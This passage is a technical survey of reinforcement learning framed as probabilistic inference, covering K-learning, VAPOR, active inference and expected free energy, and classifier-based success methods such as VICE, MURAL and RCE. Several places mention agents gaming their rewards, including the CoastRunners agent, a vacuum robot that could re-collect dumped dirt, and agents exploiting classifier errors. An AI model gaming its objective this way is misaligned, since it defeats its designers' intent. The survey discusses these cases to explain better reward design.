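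O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a smaller change to the standard scheme, called K-learning. It exponentiates the value an action might have and then averages over the agent's beliefs about that value. The same operation sent the robot down the stairs, but its optimism is useful when the payoff is a fixed fact that the agent can discover, because it leads the agent to find out. At K-learning's best temperature in this problem, about 0.1, the agent chooses the unknown action first with probability 0.94. After that, the uncertainty is gone and the best temperature drops to 0, so the agent takes the action with the highest payoff. Its regret is at most 2.2.

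In longer problems, K-learning adds a bonus to each estimated reward:

bonus = σ²β / 2n(s, a)

where β is 1 divided by the temperature, σ is a constant and n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has already taken action a in state s. It resembles the σ²/2 that noisy rewards add, with one important difference. K-learning's bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience, while the noise bonus stays however often the agent tries the action. K-learning also averages over next states in the ordinary way, so it is optimistic about what it does not know and not about chance.

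A harder test, DeepSea, is a square grid in which the agent starts at the top left and falls one row at each step, moving left or right. Moving right incurs a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent has to go right every time to reach it. Soft Q-learning's learning time grew exponentially with the size of the grid, while Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well on large grids. Versions with small neural networks showed the same pattern. On a wider set of tests, soft Q-learning also did worse on some basic tasks. O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute this to its temperature, which they had set high enough for DeepSea but which caused too many random actions elsewhere. They also say that methods in this family perform extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty, which explains why so many people use them.

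### Actions that belong together

Replacing the artificial posterior with a true one isn't enough if the agent applies it one action at a time. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) uses a chain of states to show why. At each state the agent can leave and receive a reward of 0, or move right and receive a tiny negative reward. The last state gives a fixed reward of either +1 or −1, and the agent considers both equally likely.

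The optimal plan is either to leave at once or to go all the way, so the probability that moving right is best is one half at every state. An agent that draws each action separately with that probability usually leaves partway, which is never optimal. The expected number of attempts before it reaches the end doubles with each extra state and is about half a million for 20 states. Soft Q-learning has the same problem.

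The solution is to also condition on the earlier actions having been optimal. If moving right was the best first step, then the last state must give a reward of +1, so the agent should keep moving right. It reaches the end in two attempts on average. Thompson sampling also takes two, because the agent samples one world and follows the optimal policy for that world throughout the attempt. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that the two methods visit each state-action pair with the same average probability.

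Computing this probability exactly is usually impossible, so they approximate it with a method called VAPOR. It chooses λ(s, a), the probability of visiting state s and taking action a, to maximise

Σ λ(s, a) × [E r(s, a) + σ(s, a) √(−2 log λ(s, a))]

subject to the dynamics. Here E r is the agent's estimate of the reward, and σ(s, a) measures how unsure that estimate is. The second term rewards visits to poorly understood places, and more so if the agent would otherwise rarely go there. VAPOR in effect sets a separate temperature for every state and action, where K-learning has a single one. An agent can then act randomly where it is ignorant and decisively where it isn't.

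VAPOR reaches the end of the chain on the first attempt, and it learned DeepSea faster than K-learning and two forms of Thompson sampling. Its average regret grows only with about the square root of the number of steps, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes particular kinds of prior, and the optimisation problem grows with the number of states, actions and steps. A looser version for large problems trains a neural network. On 57 Atari games, this version matched the peak score of a similar agent without entropy regularisation in about half as many frames, and the peak score of that agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about two-thirds as many.

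de Vries and colleagues treat ignorance differently. They add the agent's belief, its current probability for each possible environment, to the state. An action that teaches the agent something now leads to a better-informed state, and expected return already includes the benefit. The agent needs no optimism, and optimism would do harm: conditioning on success in this larger model makes the agent's beliefs too rosy along with the rewards and the dynamics. They therefore hold the way beliefs change fixed and let inference alter only the policy. Repeating the update leads in principle to the best possible balance between exploring and using what is known. Exact planning over beliefs is hopeless in most problems of interest, so their program learns an approximate belief and simulates possible futures. In a grid with a hidden goal and in a task of finding a function's maximum, more simulation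 made learning faster. K-learning's bonus is a cheap substitute for this planning, while active inference adds a separate term to the planning score for the information an action is expected to bring.

An exponential likelihood can also remove information that an exploring agent needs. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) studies agents choosing among options whose payoffs drift over time. With an exponential likelihood, the speed of the drift affects only a constant that cancels out of the posterior, so the agent looks equally far ahead whether payoffs change quickly or slowly. The paper's method uses the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, instead.

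### Inference over whole policies

Thompson sampling picks a complete policy because the agent is unsure about its environment. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) also assigns probabilities to complete policies, but for an agent that knows its environment. Each deterministic policy gets a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return, and an action's probability is the total probability of the policies that prescribe it.

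Because this method averages over chance first, it does not favour risky routes. It gives the robot a 0.05 probability of taking the stairs, as structured variational inference does, and the two methods agree on any single choice. They differ when the agent can return to a state. In one of Tolpin's examples, the first action gives no reward and returns the agent to the start half the time, while the second gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Policy inference gives the second action a probability of e/(1 + e), or 0.73. The maximum-entropy policy gives it a probability of 0.55, because each return to the start lets the agent collect more entropy.

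In a slippery grid world, a maximum-entropy agent sometimes walked into the outer walls because a wasted move still added entropy. Policy inference avoided this, because a deterministic policy that walks into a wall keeps doing so until the agent slips free.

The approximation can reintroduce optimism, however. Tolpin's program simulates ten candidate policies side by side and copies those that score well. If each candidate faces its own random outcomes, the program copies lucky candidates as readily as good ones. In a small grid with a swamp beside the goal, the agent often took the short route past the swamp under this setup. When all the candidates faced the same random outcomes, it mostly stepped away from the swamp first.

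The scale of the rewards still matters. In a driving task with flat tyres and few spares, the trained agent reached its destination on 47 per cent of trips in the first version of the task, and on 57 per cent after Tolpin divided all the rewards by five. Larger rewards should concentrate the posterior on the best policies, so the approximation probably caused the lower figure. A standard maximum-entropy method reached 58 per cent, and Tolpin does not claim that policy inference gets higher returns in general. His agent also draws a new action at each step from the combined probabilities, so it can begin one policy and finish another. In a known environment this reduces the return somewhat. On Tarbouriech and colleagues' chain, where the agent still has to learn the reward in the last state, switching between policies in this way is why the agent was so slow.

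### Which procedure to use

The choice depends on whether actions have random results and whether the agent already knows the odds and the rewards.

| | The agent knows the odds and rewards | The agent still has to learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Each action has one result | Exact inference | Thompson sampling, K-learning, VAPOR or planning over beliefs |
| Results vary by chance | Structured variational inference, or inference over whole policies | The same four, averaging over chance before exponentiating |

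In the top left cell, exact and structured inference give the same policy. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) adds that if the dynamics are nearly deterministic, the accuracy of the available approximation may matter more than which procedure is right in theory. It also warns against planning a fixed sequence of actions when outcomes are uncertain, because such a plan cannot react to what happens. For example, a robot following a fixed plan could not turn back after slipping on the first stair.

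Random outcomes and ignorance of the environment are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. Soft Q-learning fails on DeepSea even though that environment has no randomness. Structured variational inference keeps the robot away from a stairwell whose risk is known, but gives it no reason to test a stairwell that might be safe.

The methods in the right-hand column also need a new input from the designer, a prior over environments. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' problem, if the designer were wrongly certain that the second action gave a reward of −2, a K-learning agent would have no reason to try it and would almost never discover the mistake.

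## Specifying a preferred distribution of outcomes

Control as inference converts a reward into a probability of success. In active inference, the designer instead specifies how probable each outcome ought to be, and the agent acts to bring the outcomes it predicts as close as possible to that distribution. Advocates say that specifying a distribution makes a reward function unnecessary, but critics say that the distribution is a reward function in another notation.

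The approach comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and others developed it as a theory of how brains perceive and act. In this theory, an animal has a model of its world that includes its normal conditions, such as a body temperature near 37 °C. The surprise of an outcome is the negative log of its probability under the model, so a temperature of 41 °C is very surprising. The animal can reduce surprise by revising its beliefs to fit what it senses, or by acting to bring about what it expects, for instance by moving into the shade.

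In an artificial agent, a preference distribution P*(s) over states takes the place of the animal's expectations. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) point out in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that someone generally has to supply this distribution in advance, because these agents usually can't learn what they should do.

### Translating between rewards and preferences

A designer who already has a reward for each state can convert it into preferences:

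P*(s) = exp(r(s)/α) / Σ exp(r(s′)/α)

Here α is the temperature, and the sum runs over all states. Conversely, r(s) is α log P*(s) plus a constant. At temperature 1, two states whose rewards differ by 2.2 have preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, and halving the temperature changes these to about 0.99 and 0.01. A preference of exactly zero would correspond to an infinitely negative reward.

Even after the translation, the two kinds of agent can still behave differently, because a reward-maximising agent maximises the average of log P*, whereas an active inference agent minimises its expected free energy.

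### The three terms of expected free energy

The standard agent lists possible plans, meaning fixed sequences of actions, and gives each one a score. (Papers on active inference call these sequences policies.) In the form that Nuijten and de Vries (2026) use in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, the score has three parts, and lower is better:

G(plan) = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the KL divergence of the state distribution the agent predicts under the plan from the one the designer prefers, KL(q(s | plan) ‖ P*(s)). It is the only term that includes the designer's preferences.

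Ambiguity, the average entropy of the observation given the state, measures how unreliable the agent's observations will be in the states it visits. Suppose two corridors lead equally well to a robot's charging dock. In the first, the position sensor is always right. In the second, it reports one of two positions at random, which has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. Each step in the second corridor adds 0.69 to the plan's score, so the robot takes the first.

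Novelty is the amount the agent expects to learn about how its world works. If a lift either always goes up or always goes down, and the robot thinks both equally likely, one ride will show which is true and has a novelty of 0.69. If the robot already knows that the lift goes up or down at random, the result of a ride is just as hard to predict, but its novelty is zero. Torresan and colleagues' version has separate novelty terms for what the agent learns about its sensors and about the effects of its actions.

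The standard scheme gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G). It then adds up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

Researchers define expected free energy in several ways that are not interchangeable. Some definitions state preferences over states and others over observations. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, shows that with preferences over observations, the four common formulas agree only when the agent's sensors could produce the preferred distribution. For example, if a thermometer is right 80 per cent of the time, no pattern of real temperatures would make it read "warm" 95 per cent of the time, so a designer can't consistently ask for that. Preferences over states avoid this restriction, but then only two of the four formulas can be derived.

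### Matching a distribution and maximising reward

Suppose that a security robot can spend each hour at the main entrance or the back door, and its designer gives these preferences of 0.9 and 0.1. If the robot chooses the main entrance with probability p, its risk is

p log(p/0.9) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.1)

This is zero when p is 0.9 and 0.105 when p is 1, so a robot that minimises risk spends a tenth of its hours at the back door. An agent that maximises reward minimises the cross-entropy instead:

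−p log 0.9 − (1 − p) log 0.1

The cross-entropy is 0.325 when p is 0.9 and falls to 0.105 when p is 1, so a robot that minimizes cross-entropy never visits the back door. Risk is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the robot's own distribution over places. Subtracting that entropy makes risk lowest when p is 0.9, so a robot that minimizes risk sometimes visits the back door.

For a patrol, the nine-to-one mixture may be what the designer wants. But if the second state is lying at the bottom of a stairwell, and the designer wrote 0.1 to express a strong dislike, the robot will deliberately fall down the stairs one time in ten. The designer has to know whether the algorithm treats the numbers as how often to visit each state or as how strongly to avoid it.

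No fixed reward for the two places could produce the patrol reliably. If the main entrance has the higher reward, always going there is best, and if the rewards are equal, every mixture is equally good. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) generalizes this point. An ordinary reinforcement learning objective is linear in how often the agent visits each state, so each visit to a state is worth the same however many there are. Expected free energy also contains the entropy of the agent's states, which makes the objective curved. Researchers call this kind of problem a convex Markov decision process.

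In such a problem, the value of each visit depends on the agent's current behaviour. If ambiguity is left out, this value is log P*(s) − log q(s) − 1, where q(s) is how often the agent is in state s at that time. If the robot is at the main entrance 99 per cent of the time, an hour there is worth −1.10 and an hour at the back door is worth 1.30. When it reaches the nine-to-one mixture, both are worth −1 and the robot has no reason to change its behaviour. Milosevic and his co-authors find the best policy by repeatedly calculating these values and running one round of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on them. With a fixed model of the world, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds. Their analysis becomes much harder when the agent also relearns its model from data its own policy has collected.

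The standard scheme instead scores each plan separately. A plan that is certain to reach the main entrance has a risk of 0.105, and one that is certain to reach the back door has a risk of 2.30. Taking exp(−G) turns these scores back into 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that samples its plan from those probabilities visits the back door a tenth of the time, but one that takes the most probable plan never does.

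Even then, the entropy in the risk term can favour unreliable actions. Suppose one route always takes the security robot to the main entrance, while another leaves it at the back door a quarter of the time. The reliable route has a risk of 0.105 and the unreliable one 0.092, so the robot takes the unreliable one.

The delivery robot with the ramp and the stairwell shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Active inference averages over the real chance of a fall, but it adds 0.69 to the stairs' score because their outcome is uncertain. At temperature 1, the robot takes the stairs with probability 0.09, compared with 0.05 under structured variational inference.

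A designer also has to decide what counts as a separate state. If the map lists the back door as three positions, each with the same reward as before, the preferences become 0.75 for the main entrance and 0.25 for the three back-door positions combined. Listing the lanes of one road as separate actions had a similar effect on the van.

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) separates these objectives into their component terms. Adding a correction to ordinary approximate inference that stops the planner from assuming lucky outcomes gives cross-entropy planning, which maximises expected reward. Adding a bonus for the entropy of each action's results gives risk-minimising planning, and further terms for what the agent observes give planning with the full expected free energy. The same preferences and model can therefore produce three different behaviours,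 depending on which terms the designer includes.

### When active inference does maximise reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when the difference disappears. They convert rewards into preferences with the formula above and let the temperature approach zero. The preferences then concentrate on the states with the highest reward, and the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent chooses the one whose future states are most varied, which keeps its options open. At higher temperatures, the entropy still affects the choice of plan, and the agent may give up some reward for more varied outcomes.

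Even at zero temperature, the standard scheme is guaranteed to choose the best action only when it plans one step ahead. Nuijten and de Vries describe the kind of case in which a fixed plan fails. Suppose a short route has a left and a right passage, one of them is blocked, and the robot can see which only when it arrives. Getting through is worth 1 and getting stuck is worth 0, while a longer route is always worth 0.7. "Enter and go left" and "enter and go right" are each worth 0.5 on average, so a robot that compares fixed plans takes the longer route. A robot whose plan can depend on what it sees on arrival expects a value of 1 from the short route. Replanning after every step doesn't help the first robot, because it has already set off on the longer route.

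A newer scheme called sophisticated inference solves this by working backwards from the last step. It assumes that in every later state the agent will take the action with the lowest expected free energy from there. Da Costa and his co-authors prove that, at zero temperature and over any finite number of steps, this coincides with backward induction, the classical method for finding an optimal policy. Their proofs assume the agent already knows the dynamics and the rewards.

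### Four ways to write the preferences

Torresan and colleagues tested how much the form of the preferences matters when the agent has to learn the dynamics. They compared hard preferences, which put nearly all the probability on one state, with soft preferences, which spread it over several states according to their distance from the goal. They also compared using one preference distribution throughout with goal shaping, in which the designer marks out a path by giving a different distribution for each time step.

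The task was to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each move had a fixed effect, which the agents did not know at the start. Each agent had 200 episodes of five time steps and considered all 256 sequences of four moves, of which only six reach the goal. There were ten agents for each design.

| | One distribution for every step | A different distribution for each step |
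|---|---|---|
| Hard preferences | Success fell sharply around episode 50 and recovered; at least 60 per cent of agents then succeeded in most episodes | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft preferences | Much the same, with a deeper fall around episode 50 | Slower learning, and some failures even after episode 17 |

Without goal shaping, agents with soft preferences spent 15 per cent of their time steps at the goal, and those with hard preferences spent 14.2 per cent. An agent that always succeeded would have spent 20 per cent there, because the goal takes four moves to reach and only the last of the five steps remains. With ten agents in each group, the difference of 0.8 percentage points is too small to justify recommending one design over the other.

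Goal shaping made a much larger difference, but it requires the designer to already know a path to the goal. Agents also learned less about the grid with shaping. Those without shaping eventually found all six successful routes, and the paper suggests that they might cope better if one became blocked.

The agents without goal shaping also often assigned a lower risk to plans that fail than to plans that succeed. This happened because an agent that has rarely tried a plan predicts a nearly flat distribution over the cells, and a flat distribution is closer to a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong cell is.

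Suppose the preference is 0.92 for the goal and 0.01 for each of the other eight cells. At a single step, the risk is 0.08 if the agent is certain of reaching the goal, 4.6 if it is certain of reaching another cell, and 1.9 if it considers all nine cells equally likely. A plan known to reach the goal on its fourth move passes through three other cells first, so its total risk is 13.9. A plan whose results are completely unknown at all four steps looks much better, with a total of 7.6. With hard preferences and goal shaping, the correct path matches the preference at every step, and its total risk is 0.33.

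Two other parts of the scheme limited the damage. The agents gave less weight to plans that explained their past observations poorly, and they added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with each action. Since all six correct plans begin by moving right or down, one of those two moves usually had the highest total. An agent that follows a mysterious plan also finds out where it leads, which can correct the mistake.

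Soft preferences with goal shaping had a different problem. In a grid where each move has only one possible result, the agent is always in exactly one cell, so no plan can match a preference spread over several cells. Successful and unsuccessful plans had similar risks.

### Whether preferences replace rewards

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) argue for this approach in *Active inference*. They argue that active inference treats reward as just another observation, which an agent may or may not prefer. The agent, not its environment, then determines what counts as rewarding, so different agents can prefer different things, and an agent can learn its preferences from experience.

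Torresan and his co-authors reply that choosing the preference distribution "effectively corresponds" to designing a reward function. Hard preferences are like a sparse reward, soft preferences like a dense one, and goal shaping like the extra rewards designers add to guide an agent towards its goal. They also note that larger applications commonly use high values of the environment's own reward as the preferred observation. Any flaw in that reward, like the one in CoastRunners, then becomes a flaw in the preferences.

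Sajid and colleagues' own experiments support much of this reply. Their agents looked for a Frisbee on a three-by-three frozen lake and had to avoid a hole. The designers gave log preferences of 4 for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, which makes the Frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole in the preferred distribution. On a lake that didn't change, a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent with matching rewards behaved almost identically to the agent with these preferences.

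When the Frisbee and the hole changed places several times, active inference scored 98.9 out of 100, while the reinforcement learning agents scored between 64 and 66. However, its model already included both possible layouts, so it could recognise a switch after one failure, while the other agents had to unlearn what they knew. The advantage came from this model of the world, which a designer can give to either kind of agent, and the paper acknowledges that a reinforcement learning agent with a similar addition might do as well.

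Learning the preferences would remove more of the designer's work, but the result depends on what the agent learns from. In another experiment, Sajid and colleagues started with no preferences and let each agent come to prefer the outcomes it experienced most often. Some agents happened to find the Frisbee repeatedly and learned to seek it. Others kept falling into the hole and learned to prefer holes, and in one set of runs the agent went straight to the hole after five trials. Sajid and colleagues count this as success under active inference, where the aim is to maintain a consistent way of life, but they agree that it would be undesirable for a designer who wanted the agent to reach the Frisbee.

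Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, learn an agent's preferences from an expert at the task. They regard setting preferences as "the same question as how to design the rewards", and they train a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from the expert's attempts. The network predicts from the current observation what the expert would see next, and the agent prefers outcomes to which the network assigns high probability.

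This helps when an agent must first move away from a goal to reach it. In MountainCar, a standard test, a weak car must roll backwards to gain enough speed to climb a hill. An agent that preferred to be near the top learned very little, while the agent with expert preferences learned the task. The method also did better than an established method for inferring a reward from demonstrations, both on MountainCar and on a pole-balancing task. Directly copying the expert's actions worked about as well as using expert preferences on MountainCar and better on pole balancing. The designer no longer has to write the preferences, but needs an expert and must accept the expert's habits along with the goal.

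### The dark room problem

An agent that only minimised surprise could do well by finding a dark, silent room and staying there, since it could predict everything that happened. Critics of active inference call this the dark room problem.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal that expects food, light and company would find a dark room very surprising and would leave. In terms of expected free energy, the room has a high risk because it has a low probability under the preference distribution. This answers the objection for any agent with suitable preferences, but it concedes the critics' main point that minimising free energy doesn't supply a goal. The designer, or evolution in the case of an animal, has to put one into the preferences.

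Another reply is that the agent is curious and would leave the room to learn something. The ambiguity term can't provide this motive, because a sensor that always reads "black" is perfectly predictable and so has zero ambiguity. Novelty can, but only while there is something left to learn. Sajid and colleagues tested agents with no preferences, which at first explored the lake efficiently, without revisiting places they had already seen. When the lake didn't change, these agents reached the Frisbee and the hole equally often, and the researchers expect their behaviour to become purposeless once they have learned the layout. The agents that learned to prefer holes stayed in what was effectively a dark room.

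### What the built-in exploration is worth

Expected free energy already contains a reason to explore, without an added bonus like K-learning's. The scale of the preferences sets the balance between exploration and the agent's other goals, although Sajid and colleagues argue that no separate setting is needed for this. In the frozen lake, the log preferences for the Frisbee and the hole differed by 8, while finding out which of two equally likely layouts is the real one is worth 0.69. Halving the log preferences would double the relative weight of information.

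The exploration clearly helps in tasks where the agent has to find something out. Nuijten and de Vries built a maze in which one of two locations is the goal and a cue reveals which. The right location gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives −1, and a safe alternative gives 0.33. After visiting the cue, the agent continues from a random place, so its later moves have to depend on where it is. Planners with no information term did not seek the cue, and planners restricted to fixed sequences of actions could not use it reliably. Those that combined the information terms with flexible plans solved the maze. Nuijten and colleagues likewise found that the full objective did better than reduced versions in three grid worlds.

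In Shin and colleagues' control tasks, by contrast, removing the information term made no significant difference, and on the pole-balancing task the agent without it learned faster at first. They suspect the term was unstable early in training, before the agent had a good model of its world.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* compares this kind of exploration with the best methods from reinforcement learning theory and proves that novelty shrinks too quickly. After n attempts at an action, the error in its estimated value is typically proportional to 1/√n, while the novelty is proportional to 1/n. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 makes the error 10 times smaller and the novelty 100 times smaller. An agent that always takes the action with the best total score can therefore underestimate the best action after unlucky early attempts and never try it again because the remaining novelty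 is too small. In the paper's test case this happens with a fixed probability, so the agent's average regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

Choosing actions at random according to their scores doesn't solve the problem, because at a fixed temperature the agent keeps taking bad actions at a steady rate, and its regret again grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The standard score also counts novelty twice, because uncertainty about an untried action increases the entropy in the risk term as well.

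To fix this, the paper uses the square root of novelty, multiplied by the range of values at stake and a slowly growing factor. Regret then grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps. But the guarantee is no better than the one for Bayes-UCBVI, which bases its bonus on uncertainty about value, and it is worse when actions have many possible results. If the reward stays the same, information seeking has no advantage in these guarantees.

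The corrected agent has an advantage over Bayes-UCBVI when someone chooses new goals after seeing the agent's data. Bayes-UCBVI's bonus is accurate for any goal fixed beforehand, but someone who has seen the data can choose a goal that exploits the bonus's errors, making regret grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes. Novelty doesn't depend on the goal, so the corrected agent remains protected, as do some older methods that measure uncertainty about the dynamics as a whole.

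The paper also proves that an active inference agent that learns its own way of grouping observations into states can prefer a worse action merely because it produces many different observations, even when the differences don't matter for the task.

Because active inference treats its preferences as fixed, it also can't learn from the goals it receives. A goal chosen by someone who knows the environment is evidence about that environment. In the paper's hardest problems, which have 10,000 states, an agent that ignores this evidence has roughly 100 times as much regret when goals change as when the goal is fixed. The best agent that uses the evidence has roughly 10 times as much.

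## Specifying success by events or examples

A preference distribution has to cover every outcome, but a designer often knows only what success looks like, such as an open door or a clean floor. The designer can name that event or collect examples of it, and an inference method can turn either into a learning signal.

### Naming an event

Levine's optimality variable stands for nothing that an observer could check. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, replace it with a real event, so that e = 1 at some step means, for example, that the door is open at that step. The designer then chooses what to condition on:

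- ALL: the event happens at every step, as when a robot has to keep its balance.
- AT: the event happens at one given step.
- ANY: the event happens at least once before the end.

ALL leads back to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with log p(e = 1 | s, a) as the reward. ANY needs a different update:

Q(s, a) = log { p(e = 1 | s, a) + p(e = 0 | s, a) E[exp(V(s′))] }

The event either happens now, or it doesn't happen now but happens later. A second success adds nothing, whereas a sum of rewards would count it too.

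Suppose one plan gives the event a probability of 0.5 at each of three independent steps, and another gives it 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95. ALL favours the first plan (0.125 against 0.002), and ANY favours the second (0.955 against 0.875). Fu and colleagues found the same difference in a simulated arm that throws a block at a target. The average distance from the target was about equal under the two queries, but the closest approach was 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL.

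Defining success as a well-chosen event can remove a loophole in the reward function. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for picking up dirt can earn more by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. If its goal is instead the event "the floor is clean", it has no reason to do this. Someone still has to supply the probability that the floor is clean, which is hard to write as a formula when the robot's only sensor is a camera.

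### Learning to recognise success

The designer can instead supply states in which the event has happened, and a program can train a classifier to recognise such states. The classifier also needs examples of failure. The simplest approach collects these from a random policy, trains the classifier once and uses its output as the reward.

This usually fails, because a trained agent reaches states that the random policy never visited. The classifier's output is unreliable in those states, and the agent learns to reach the ones it scores too highly. The agent is exploiting the classifier as a proxy reward, as the CoastRunners agent exploited the game's score. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that a fixed set of failure examples can prevent this only if it covers the entire state space.

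Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, repeatedly runs the current policy, labels the states it visits as failures, retrains the classifier to separate them from the designer's examples, and improves the policy. A state that the classifier wrongly classifies as a success therefore loses its high score once the agent has visited it.

"Variational Inverse Control with Events" compares VICE with a fixed classifier and with an agent that received a true reward of 1 whenever it was in the goal region. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials, using the ANY query.

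| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering through a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Walking a four-legged "ant" to a point | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing an object with a robot arm, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal and, with the fixed classifier, ended up farther away. VICE did better than the true reward on two tasks, probably because its classifier's output rises gradually as the agent approaches the goal, like a dense reward. The ant's results varied so much between trials that VICE's advantage on that task could be chance.

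### What adding visited states cannot fix

Labelling every visited state as a failure also mislabels the agent's real successes. If a simple classifier trains on equal numbers of examples and visited states, its best score for a state is

p(s) / [p(s) + q(s)]

where p(s) is the state's share of the examples and q(s) its share of the visits. A false success has p(s) = 0, so its score drops to 0 as it should. But a true success that the agent has not yet reached scores 1, and this falls to one half when the agent visits it as often as it appears in the examples. VICE compensates by including the policy's own action probabilities in the classifier's formula.

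VICE also needs many examples, which are hard to collect on a physical robot. Singh and colleagues used only 80 per task and had the robot ask a person whether 25 to 75 of the images it saw during training showed success. Each time, they chose the image with the highest success score, because only a state classified as a success can be a false success. The usual method, choosing the image whose classification is least certain, worked less well. Success rates over ten trials were as follows.

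| Task | Fixed classifier | Visited states as failures | Questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Each task took 90 minutes to four hours of practice. On the cloth task, a hand-written reward for bringing the gripper to the right position failed because the gripper moved straight there without draping the cloth. The book task had several empty slots, and the robot learned to prefer the nearest one, whereas a single picture of the goal would have sent it to the same slot every time.

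Neither countermeasure helps when a failure and a success produce the same image. The simulated hand that hovered between the camera and the object would have fooled both the classifier and the person answering the questions.

The classifier can also become too strict. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a maze where the agent starts in one corner and all the examples are in the opposite one. A fully trained classifier can draw a sharp boundary anywhere between the two and give almost zero reward everywhere on the agent's side, so the agent has no signal to follow. Common ways of smoothing the classifier can instead create false peaks in the reward. In one test, VICE's reward was higher close to the goal in x and y coordinates, and the agent got stuck.

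Their solution is to ask how easily the classifier could be persuaded either way. For each state, they add it to the data as a success and retrain, then add it as a failure and retrain. If p₁ is the probability of success after the first retraining and p₀ the probability of failure after the second, the reward is p₁ / (p₁ + p₀). When every state is learned separately, this equals

(G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

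where G is the number of times the state appears in the examples and N the number of times the agent has visited it. A state that is in neither set scores 0.5, and after eight visits it scores 0.1. Like K-learning's bonus, this attracts the agent to unfamiliar places and fades with experience. With a neural network, the examples also influence the scores of similar states, which directs the exploration towards the goal.

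Retraining twice for every state is far too slow, so MURAL first trains a network that can approximate each retraining with a single update. It learned faster than VICE in simulated mazes, arm tasks, walking and object handling, and it solved one task after covering only about 70 per cent of the state space. But its optimism about unfamiliar states would be dangerous near the delivery robot's stairwell. Unless the network classed the bottom of the stairs as similar to a known failure, that state would score about 0.5 until the robot had fallen there.

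### Predicting future success directly

VICE learns a reward and then a policy that maximises it. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, skip the reward and train a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether the agent will succeed later. They call the method recursive classification of examples, or RCE. The quantity it estimates is the probability of success at a random future step, where each step of delay multiplies the weight by γ. The ratio C / (1 − C) equals this probability, and it satisfies

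C / (1 − C) = (1 − γ) p(e = 1 | s) + γ E[C′ / (1 − C′)]

where C′ is the classifier's output at the next state and action.

Training uses the designer's examples in place of p(e = 1 | s), so nobody has to know that probability. The classifier learns to output 1 for the examples. For any other recorded step, the target is γw / (1 + γw), where w = C′ / (1 − C′) and C′ is the classifier's output at the next step. For example, if w is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the target is 0.31, which corresponds to a probability of 0.45. The signal spreads backwards from the examples this way, and with γ at 0.9 it loses a tenth of its strength at each step.

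Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the expected updates are the same as those of ordinary value learning with a reward of (1 − γ) p(e = 1 | s). The objective is therefore still an expected reward, but the examples define the reward implicitly.

They also identify an ambiguity that affects every method of this kind. By Bayes' rule,

p(e = 1 | s) = p(s | e = 1) p(e = 1) / p(s)

The examples show how common each state is among successes, but not how often the person who collected them was in that state overall. Suppose the person puts objects on a high shelf and a low shelf equally often, but the low shelf appears four times as often as the high shelf in the robot's own records. If the program uses those records to estimate p(s), the overall frequency of each state, its estimated probability of success will be four times as high for the high shelf, although that shelf may be much harder for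 the robot to reach.

Assuming the worst possible p(s) avoids this mistake. The best policy then minimises a distance between the states the agent visits and the designer's examples, so the agent tries to reach many kinds of example rather than only the easiest. This is close to active inference's goal of matching a preference distribution, except that the number of examples of each kind sets the preferences. A designer who photographs the back door once for every nine pictures of the main entrance may get a robot that goes to the back door a tenth of the time.

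In tests on seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 examples each, RCE did better than VICE, several other methods that learn a reward, and SQIL, which gives every example a reward of 1 and everything else 0. None of the others made progress on hammering a nail or picking an object from a bin. RCE also learned from images to reach for objects whose size changed every time, so it could not exactly reproduce any previous example. It failed on image versions of the harder tasks, and its predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated. Although RCE has no separate reward, its policy still maximises a classifier's output, so it may still find states where the classifier is wrong.

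### A dense signal from one desired outcome

Sometimes the designer can specify a single state g, such as a window's open position. In 2021, Rudner, Pong and colleagues, in *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, derived a dense reward for such tasks by conditioning on the agent reaching g. If it must do so at a fixed time, structured variational inference gives the objective

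E[log p(g | s, a) − Σ KL(π‖prior)]

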